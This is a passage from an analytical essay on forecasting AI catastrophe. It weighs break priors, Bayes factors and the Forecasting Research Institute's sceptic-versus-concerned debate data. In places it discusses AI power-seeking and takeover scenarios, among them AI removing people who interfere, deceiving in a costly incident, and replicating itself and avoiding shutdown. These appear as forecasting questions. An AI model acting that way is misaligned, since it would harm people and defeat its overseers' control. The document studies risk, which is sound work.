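The public evidence has other possible explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits the published scores as a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay thinks that METR is probably right about the current pace but that the doubling is more recent. Hiring could also have contributed, since two of the 11 researchers METR quotes named it as a major factor. The error bars are wide enough that some of the pattern could be noise.

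The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). In this account, OpenAI's progress sped up by a factor of about two in 2024, and since OpenAI then led the field, the whole frontier appeared to speed up. Anthropic's progress didn't change pace until late 2025, when it sped up by a similar factor and Anthropic caught up. If so, each company sped up once rather than the field speeding up twice, and both changes could have the same cause. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning came later at Anthropic. Nobody credited AI research assistants for OpenAI's change in 2024, because the assistants were not good enough then.

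Epoch AI's published scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. These rates depend on the scores of three models, each uncertain by a few points. Anthropic had also already released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation only if the early version of the method had little effect.

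The indices also differ over the latest period, with Anthropic's showing a recent acceleration and Epoch AI's showing none. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and autonomous tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the top of the range. If so, progress may have sped up in some kinds of ability and continued at its old pace in others.

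The hazard estimate depends a good deal on whether 2024 and 2025 count as one break or two. The explanations also imply different futures. If the main cause is AI doing AI research, the pace should keep increasing, but if it is the late arrival of reinforcement learning, the slope should change once and then stay constant, as it did at OpenAI after 2024.

### Discoveries

Test scores and loss don't directly measure what AI does in the world. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks instead at how often people and AI systems were making discoveries. It takes January 2026 as a possible break and looks for a change of slope in dozens of public records. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. Mathematics probably sped up, though the value of new results is hard to measure. Seven records of algorithms and optimisation showed no clear change.

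The Poisson method applies directly to the vulnerability counts. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 up to 24 June. With a prior mean of ten a year and a break at the start of 2026, the Bayes factor for a change in the rate is about 35 million. But the Poisson distribution assumes that the flaws are found independently, and one AI-assisted search can find several at once. If the flaws came in batches of three, there would be only 3 and 12 separate events, and the Bayes factor would be about 60.

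Even a real change in this rate would not necessarily mean that AI got better at the work. METR notes that people may be spending more to look for vulnerabilities. Many of the new ones are also minor. cURL's maintainers rated 22 of the 36 as low severity. The security company VulnCheck found that total reported vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months after disclosure, so the 10% figure may still rise.

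One of the flat records changed within three months. METR saw no acceleration in the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered its best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October OpenAI published a faster method, found by AI, that lowers the value to 2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November OpenAI added an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The fall to 2.25 is fifty times as large as the six earlier improvements combined. The proof rules out any further fall, so this record can contain a large jump but no new trend.

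### From capability to catastrophe

A break in capability is evidence of a change in catastrophe rates only if such a break is more likely when those rates have changed than when they have not. Suppose an acceleration like the recent one had a 90% chance of appearing if catastrophe rates had changed and a 60% chance if they had not. The Bayes factor for a change in those rates would then be 1.5, which would raise a 10% prior to about 14%, even if nobody doubted the acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put the two chances closer together, given their argument about deployment, while many pessimists would put them further apart. The link between capability and catastrophe therefore needs its own evidence.

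## Testing whether the AI dispute comes down to the break prior

People can share a break prior and still disagree about how dangerous a break would be. For a catastrophe, the forecast that allows for both continuity and a break is the mixture

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = (1-b)\,p_0 + b\,p_1$$

Here b is the break prior for the forecast window, p₀ is the chance of a catastrophe in that window without a break, and p₁ is the chance with one. The date of the break affects p₁, because a dangerous regime that begins in 2095 leaves only five years for a catastrophe to occur by 2100.

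If optimists and pessimists differ mainly in b, they should roughly agree on p₁. An optimist who became convinced that a break was coming would then become about as worried as a pessimist.

### Eight weeks of argument

The best data for checking this come from the eight-week debate between sceptics and concerned participants that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

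The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The two sides argued on a forum, and every fortnight each participant had a call with an opponent and tried to summarise the opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

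The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

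Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Recruitment explains some of it, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. By the end, the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group differed by less than half a percentage point.

Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Their reasons bear more on p₁ than on b. Three cited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. One had learned that the record of extinctions after humans arrived was less bleak than they had assumed, and another now gave more weight to AI taking over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason. Nobody said that powerful AI now seemed less likely, though one of the three who cited new attention to AI risk hoped for a slowdown in research, which would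 lower b as well.

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, did not select people for disagreeing. Hadshar counts 169 forecasters, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. These medians differ by a factor of eight, compared with 167 between the two groups of 11. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

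These forecasts are all more than three years old, and on at least one question AI has since advanced faster than either side of the tournament expected. The median superforecaster thought an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The participants may well give different numbers today, but their 2023 answers are still useful for working out what they disagreed about.

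### One forecast, two unknowns

We can't recover b from a forecast of catastrophe alone. Rearranging the mixture gives

$$b=\frac{P(\text{catastrophe})-p_0}{p_1-p_0}$$

so every choice of p₀ and p₁ gives a different b. The table starts from the final medians and assumes that both groups put p₀ at 0.01%. The other shared values are invented for illustration, and nobody in the study stated them.

| Shared assumption | Sceptics | Concerned |
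|---|---|---|
| p₁ is 25% for both | b = 0.4% | b = 80% |
| b is 50% for both | p₁ = 0.2% | p₁ = 40% |

In the top row, the two groups disagree only about whether a break will come, and in the bottom row, only about what it would do. Both rows reproduce 0.12% and 20%.

Because p₁ can't exceed 100%, b must be at least 20% for the median concerned participant and at least about 0.1% for the median sceptic. The two could therefore share any break prior between 20% and 100%.

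The sceptics' b is also very sensitive to p₀, the chance of catastrophe without a break. If they put p₀ at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the b in the top row falls from 0.4% to 0.08%. With forecasts this low, a small risk unrelated to a break can make up most of the total.

### Three candidate breaks

Separating b from p₁ requires naming a particular break and asking how likely it is and how dangerous the world would be with and without it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked three questions that come close to this, though they did not phrase them in terms of breaks.

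One question was whether anyone would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work. Another was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. A third was when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer to this third question was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

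To convert those dates to probabilities, we assume that each is the point at which displacement becomes as likely as not, and that the hazard is constant. Under these assumptions, the chance of displacement by 2100 is 12% for the sceptics and 91% for the concerned. The last column below shows the result of replacing the sceptics' b with the concerned group's while keeping the sceptics' p₀ and p₁.

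| Break | b (sceptics, concerned) | p₀ (sceptics, concerned) | p₁ (sceptics, concerned) | Sceptics' forecast with the other group's b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90%, 88% | 0.01% for both (assumed) | 0.13%, 23% | 0.12% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070 | 2%, 43% | 0.1%, 20% | 0.5%, 26% | 0.27% |
| AI displaces humans by 2100 | 12%, 91% | 0.01% for both (assumed) | 0.9%, 22% | 0.9% |

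No figure in the last column is close to 20%. If powerful AI is the break, the groups agree on b and disagree only about p₁. That definition is a bit unfair to the thesis, though, because many sceptics think AI could reach this standard without ending the present regime. They expect robots to lag and a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also give a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% among the concerned.

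For the growth question, participants forecast the risk of catastrophe if the growth occurred, and the researchers calculated the risk without it from each person's other answers. The figures in the table are separate medians, so they needn't combine exactly into the main forecasts. The groups were far apart on b, with every sceptic giving a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group. But exchanging their break priors would barely change either forecast, because the concerned group thought a catastrophe nearly as likely without the growth as with it. Those two estimates were close partly because the question excluded output from AI that humans did not control, so production by an AI that had seized the world's factories would not count as growth.

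The participants also disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no connection. Even within the concerned group, two members with the aliases Vincent and Stella gave opposite answers. Vincent gave catastrophe a 60% chance with the growth and 14% without it, because rapid growth would show that very powerful AI existed. Stella gave it a 1% chance with the growth and 20% without it, because the growth would show that people had learned to control such AI. Their estimates of b were fairly close, at 35% and 52%.

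Displacement is the most favourable of the three breaks for the thesis. Above the assumed background risk, the groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about 180, which splits into a factor of about 8 for b and 23 for p₁. This split assumes a constant hazard, but the sceptics' median date of 2450 is consistent with any probability below 50% for displacement by 2100. If they think the hazard is very low now and will rise in later centuries, their b might be 3%. The factors would then be about 30 for b and 6 for p₁, so b would account for most of the gap. Even so, sceptics who adopted the concerned group's b would reach only about 3.4%.

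The result in percentage points looks different if we change the concerned group's number instead. Giving them the sceptics' 12% chance of displacement would cut their forecast from 20% to 2.6%. That closes most of the gap in points, but the change is still a factor of about eight. Someone who reports only percentage points can therefore make b look decisive or trivial by choosing whose forecast to adjust.

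### A car with a stuck accelerator

The participants' own explanations support the thesis more than these numbers do. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the assumption that change is slow, so for them it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving beside something smarter than themselves, because they started from the fate of less intelligent species.

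In one call, Wesley, a concerned participant, compared the situation to a car with its accelerator stuck. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the journey so far predicts that the car will stay on the road. Wesley thought the participants could argue about the tyres or the traffic, but that they really disagreed about whether the situation was stable, which is very close to disagreeing about a break.

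Wesley then tried to find out whether he and his opponent, Blake, disagreed about anything else. He asked whether Blake would still think humans would probably survive if a far more intelligent alien species arrived on Earth, did not care about humans and wanted a different atmosphere. If so, they disagreed about how hard humans are to kill, and if not, about whether AI would become anything like the aliens. Wesley was asking for p₁ in the mixture. Blake agreed that this was the right distinction but would not rule out either explanation, and gave no number.

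Blake's main argument was that the world is too complex for any detailed story about extinction to be likely. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?", since the unforeseen outcomes might be bad too. Teshi, another concerned participant, similarly said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%.

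Choosing between these lists means choosing which outcome to expect when we know little, and that choice affects both p₁ and b. A sceptic could be certain that AI will transform the world and still list the steps between that transformation and everyone's death. So the deepest disagreement in the project is about how far the past is a guide, but it doesn't reduce to the probability of one event.

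### After the break

Most of the written disagreement about catastrophe fell into four areas. One was how soon AI would become capable enough, which is mainly a question about b. The other three were what goals AI would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and removing people who might interfere. The sceptics replied that only a small share of possible goals require the death of every human, and that nobody had shown that AI systems were likely to adopt them. Even so, a sceptic called Gus gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, but only a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

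The sceptics also gave low forecasts because they thought killing everyone would be difficult. One pointed out that people can reach Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000, only by air or sea. Another noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guineans are rural subsistence farmers, so if they alone survived, more than seven million people would be left. The concerned participants replied that a superintelligent AI could first change the world so that few people lived out of its reach, and that it would think of methods humans can't.

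We can partly measure this disagreement because the researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 1% and 32%. Dropping the requirement that AI kill nearly everyone therefore cuts the gap from a factor of 167 to a factor of 32, a large reduction that still leaves most of the disagreement in place.

The sceptics expected society to notice early harm and act on it, much as an immune system does. One of them, James, described what he called a warning paradox. His forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers were so worried, and their forecasts might be high partly because people like him were not worried. The concerned participants replied that regulation usually follows accidents, that governments had come close to nuclear war several times, and that competition would reward companies for taking risks.

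In a further survey, suggested by a participant, the researchers asked about six bad outcomes by 2100. The answers allow a sharper test. If the groups differed only in b, and these outcomes almost never happened without a break, the concerned group's probabilities should exceed the sceptics' by the same factor for every outcome. "Very low well-being" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, without extinction or a halving of the population. The researchers calculated the ratios before rounding.

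| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned divided by sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction by accident or side effect | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18 |
| Population at least halves, no extinction | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Very low well-being, through deliberate misuse | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |
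| Very low well-being, without human intent | 2.5% | 1% | 0.4 |

The ratios range from 0.4 to 800, so a difference in b alone can't explain the pattern. They vary widely even among the three kinds of extinction, where p₀ should be tiny. A defender of the thesis therefore couldn't explain all the variation by arguing that AI might make people miserable without a break, for example through surveillance, which would raise p₀ for the last two rows.

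The table also shows that the sceptics expect AI to change more than is commonly assumed. For a disaster that humanity survives, the last three rows add up to a 7.5% chance among the sceptics and 8% among the concerned group. These sums are rough because the medians come from different people, but nearly all the difference between the groups is in the probability they give to extinction.

### The next thousand years

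The groups' forecasts are much closer over a longer period. They estimated the chance that at least one of the six outcomes would happen within each of three periods, and the chance that none would happen in the next 1,000 years.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

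So the median forecasts of severe harm over the whole period were 30% and 40%. (The sceptics' column sums to more than 100% because each entry is a separate median.) If the risk is spread evenly within each period, the sceptics' figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.10% until 2100 and 0.14% over the following century. The concerned group's risk falls from about 0.56% a year to 0.05%. A concerned participant called Pascal had guessed this pattern on the forum. He thought his own side saw this century as unusually dangerous, while the sceptics expected a fairly constant risk over the next few centuries.

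This is good evidence for a version of the thesis about timing. If both groups expected a similar break eventually but disagreed about the hazard rate, their forecasts would differ greatly for 2100 and converge over the following centuries, as these do. Many sceptics said they expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but not this century.

The two groups agree on the total, but they may still disagree on p₁ for existential catastrophe. The total includes misery and population loss as well as extinction, and the sceptics may have put most of their 30% on outcomes that people would survive, as they did for the period to 2100. The groups' estimates for these broader harms before 2100 already differed by less than a factor of five. A proper test of the timing version would require both groups' estimates of the chance of extinction alone by 3023, a question the survey did not include.

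### How much a break can include

A defender of the thesis could still reply that goals, killing power and society's response may all belong to the break. So far, people have controlled their tools, no tool has had aims of its own, dangerous technologies have left survivors, and institutions have had time to react. If a break means that all these conditions end together, someone who doubts that AI will have dangerous goals also doubts the break, and the groups disagree only about whether the break will happen.

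The next table shows b and p₁ under this reply. Suppose catastrophe requires powerful AI and three further conditions. If the earlier conditions hold, the sceptics give each further one an 11% chance and the concerned give it 61%. These two figures are invented to reproduce the final medians.

| What the break includes | b (sceptics, concerned) | p₁ (sceptics, concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 90%, 88% | 0.13%, 23% |
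| Powerful AI with dangerous goals | 10%, 54% | 1.2%, 37% |
| The same, and able to kill everyone | 1.1%, 33% | 11%, 61% |
| The same, and society fails to stop it | 0.12%, 20% | 100%, 100% |

Each condition we add to the definition of the break shifts some of the disagreement from p₁ to b. By the last row, the groups agree perfectly on p₁, but only because the break is now defined as the catastrophe. We could do the same in any dispute about risk. For example, two people who disagree about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth differ only in b if we define the break as the impact.

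The wider definition makes the thesis true, but it also removes the means of choosing the break prior b and updating it. Past growth modes and the record of AI research can help someone judge how likely AI is to start a new regime, and they gave the range of 5% to 35%. They don't show whether that regime would include hostile AI that nobody could stop. A faster rise in test scores or a sharper fall in pretraining loss couldn't reveal such a regime either, unless we already knew how those measures relate to AI's goals and to society's defences.

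A weaker claim is that perhaps the same people trust old records at every step, so those who doubt a break also expect human resilience and regulation to work as before. Across all 22 participants, forecasts of rapid growth and catastrophe had a correlation of 0.72. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because the organisers had picked two groups far apart on catastrophe, and any question that also divided those groups would show a high correlation. A better test would measure the correlation within each group, or among people chosen at random. Even a high correlation there would show only that b and p₁ tend to go together, and a forecaster would still have to estimate both.

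Displacement of humans by AI is probably the fairest definition for the original thesis, since it describes a real change of regime without assuming that anyone dies. On that definition, the break prior explains a substantial part of the dispute, and perhaps most of it if the sceptics expect displacement to become likely only in later centuries. But sceptics who adopted the concerned group's b would still put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 1% to 3%, because they would still disagree with that group about what AI would want and whether people could survive it. Optimists and pessimists do differ in b, but the evidence from these two groups does not support the claim that they differ mainly in b.

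## Which observations would move the break prior

In the 2023 debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised, participants estimated the chance that AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant said 10%.

By the participants' own estimates, an AI solving any of these problems should hardly affect their views on catastrophe, even though it would be a dramatic event in mathematics. The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant put it at 20% if AI solved one and 24% if it did not.

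An observation is evidence about a break only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Two people who disagree can check this before the event:

1. They name an observation that anyone could verify, with a deadline.
2. Each states how probable it is under continuity and how probable it is under a break.
3. Each divides the second number by the first, which gives the Bayes factor if the event happens. Dividing the chances that it does not happen gives the factor for its absence.
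4. Each writes down the probability of a break that they will hold in either case.

Suppose someone thinks the chance that world output grows by more than 10% in some year before 2040 is 2% under continuity and 30% under a break. The Bayes factor for a break is then 15 if such a year occurs and 70/98, or about 0.71, if none does. Someone with a break prior of 10% is committed to raising it to about 63% in the first case and lowering it to about 7% in the second.

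We can check those two numbers against the prior. This person gives the growth a 4.8% chance overall, and averaging the two numbers, weighted by the chance of each result, gives 10%, the same as the prior. The two must match, because anyone who expects the evidence to raise their probability should raise it now. Similarly, a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%.

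Committing in advance matters because people's guesses about their own reactions are unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would follow if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the resulting risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. The median fell to 17% when the researchers later asked for about an hour's thought, so the disasters now lowered the group's forecast instead of raising it. One concerned participant cut their forecast from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because the public and governments had started to take AI risk seriously, although the group had mostly expected new policies to make little difference.

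### What an answer is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the debate, measures the usefulness of a question by its *value of information*, the amount that someone expects the answer to change their forecast. Let u be a person's present probability of catastrophe, u₁ their probability if event E happens and u₀ their probability if it does not. Then

$$\text{VOI}=P(E)\,D(u_1\,\|\,u)+\bigl(1-P(E)\bigr)\,D(u_0\,\|\,u)$$

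where

$$D(q\,\|\,u)=q\ln\frac{q}{u}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-u}$$

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the new forecast and the old one, and is zero if the forecast doesn't change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, for example, a sceptic called Eve gives a 3% chance of catastrophe whether or not AI-assisted cyberattacks become common and deadly, so that question is worth nothing to her.

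Rosenberg and colleagues express the value of each question as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The median value of participants' most valuable questions was 5.3% of that maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The researchers give two benchmark cases to show what such values mean. We can convert these cases to likelihood ratios by dividing the odds of catastrophe after the answer by the odds before it.

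| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Likelihood ratio if it happens | 0.20 | 3.45 |
| Likelihood ratio if it does not | 1.27 | 0.41 |

The concerned participant in this example thinks the event has a 5% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if not. The event might be a breakthrough in AI safety. The sceptic's event has a 67% chance if a catastrophe is coming and about a 20% chance if not, so it is some kind of warning.

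These ratios are useful but small compared with the gap between the two groups. Moving someone from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% means multiplying the odds by about 208, which would take more than four independent warnings, each with a ratio of 3.45. The ratios also concern catastrophe, so they combine the break prior with the danger after a break.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most valuable to the median member of each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were prominent alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. For the sceptics, they were superforecasters. This makes sense for forecasting, since trusted people presumably change their minds for good reasons, but it doesn't identify those reasons. Six questions had no value to the median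 member of either group, including whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies deployed AI systems.

### The best shared question

A question can be valuable to both sides without bringing them closer together. The institute therefore also calculates the *value of discrimination*, the amount by which a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. Its measure of disagreement between forecasts p and q simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds:

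$$(p-q)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

The value of discrimination is two people's current disagreement minus their expected disagreement once the answer is known. To calculate that expectation, the researchers need a single probability for the event, so they use the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

The best shared question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The answer should reduce the disagreement between the median pair, Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned), by about 5%.

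| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap is expected to fall from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points. The decrease comes entirely from the case where evaluators do not find the abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If they do find them, the gap widens to about 30 points, because Blake hardly reacts.

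Under Yael's own probabilities, Yael's average forecast after the answer must equal the forecast before it. The disagreement is expected to narrow because the calculation also gives weight to Blake, who thinks the finding is less likely. People who want a question that will settle an argument should therefore look for events whose probability they dispute, not only events they both consider important.

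One question was whether most of a list of five alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would go down to 15% if they did and up to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, would not change that estimate either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. The study's researchers expect the question to increase the disagreement between the two by about 10%, mainly because it will probably resolve as no.

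### Asking experts for better questions

Perhaps the participants had poor questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters rated the most promising questions, and seven of the eight also rated popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

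The table gives the average factor by which each event would multiply a person's probability of human extinction from AI. For forecasts near 1% or below, this factor is almost the same as a likelihood ratio.

| Event | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million unintended deaths by 2050, and the world's response does not reduce the risk | 23.2 | not asked |
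| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| A leading company's AI turns out to have behaved deceptively in a costly incident by 2030 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The large averages can depend heavily on one person. The average of 13.4 comes mostly from one superforecaster, whose probability would rise a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. Three of the others would not change their probability, and one would lower it. With so few people, the differences between individual questions were not statistically significant.

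The timing result may be more useful. The experts found questions for 2050 to 2070 about nine times as informative, on average, as questions for 2030. If they are right about what would change their views, even well-chosen observations in the next few years will leave most of their uncertainty unresolved.

### Scoring forecasts that have resolved

Some forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and domain experts assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. For each result, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for the claim that the experts understood AI progress better.

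| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The four results should count as a single surprise, because they all depended on the rapid improvement of large language models, and someone who underestimated that trend would miss all four. Together they multiply the odds by perhaps 3, which turns even odds into a 75% chance that the experts had the better picture. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent would give 65, and a probability of about 98%.

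On climate technology, however, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster said 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast progress would have produced good scores on AI and bad ones on climate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

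Optimists can also point out that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends. This result partly reflects the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. It is decent evidence that such quantities stay on trend over two or three years, but weak evidence about the rest of the century.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky set up a more careful test in 2021, when they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which they later treated as exactly 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano calculated in advance that a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 16/8, a factor of 2, and that no gold medal would favour Christiano by 92/84, a factor of about 1.1.

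In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question resolved as yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky therefore earned his factor of 2. The tournament's superforecasters, who gave the outcome a 2.3% probability, did worse than either man.

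### A point for a forecaster

Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These updates imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. He did not list an update to his probability of catastrophe.

Christiano also explained why the bet's result would provide little evidence about his deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky. He said that theorem proving had no real trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the field, so a jump there would not refute his view that progress is smooth where many people compete. He regarded the bet mostly as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought that even doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too generous and suggested a factor of 1.05, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano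 largely agreed that doubling it would be unreasonable.

A forecasting success affects the estimated risk of catastrophe only indirectly, through several steps. Suppose an observer thinks the pessimists have a 40% chance of being roughly right about catastrophe if the experts understand AI progress better than the superforecasters do, and a 30% chance if they do not. With even odds on who understands it better, the observer starts at 35%. Counting the four tournament results as one surprise raises the estimate to 37.5%. Complete proof that the experts understand AI progress better would raise it only to 40%.

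In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also had trouble finding anything better to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. Ordinary AI news can't support the view that life will stay fairly normal until a sudden end, though that view could still be correct.

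### Evidence with a common cause

We can multiply Bayes factors only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, and observations about AI often are not. Suppose a major advance in AI has an 80% chance of happening under a break and a 20% chance under continuity. Suppose also that three warning signs each have a 90% chance of appearing if the advance happens and a 10% chance if it does not.

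One sign has a probability of 74% under a break and 26% under continuity, a ratio of 2.8. Multiplying three of these gives 23. The correct calculation considers the signs together:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.9^3+0.2\times0.1^3}{0.2\times0.9^3+0.8\times0.1^3}\approx 4.0$$

Further signs of the same kind cannot raise the factor above 4, because they only confirm the advance. A new sign can raise it past 4 only if it is informative even when we already know that the advance has happened.

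Forecasters seem to make some allowance for overlap between events. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four events whose separate factors were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. These multiply to more than 1,400, but if all four events happened, the group's average probability of extinction would rise by a factor of only 10.7, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3 of its starting value. Overlap does not explain the whole gap between 1,400 and 10.7, because the researchers averaged the joint answers differently and some participants had changed their forecasts since the first survey.

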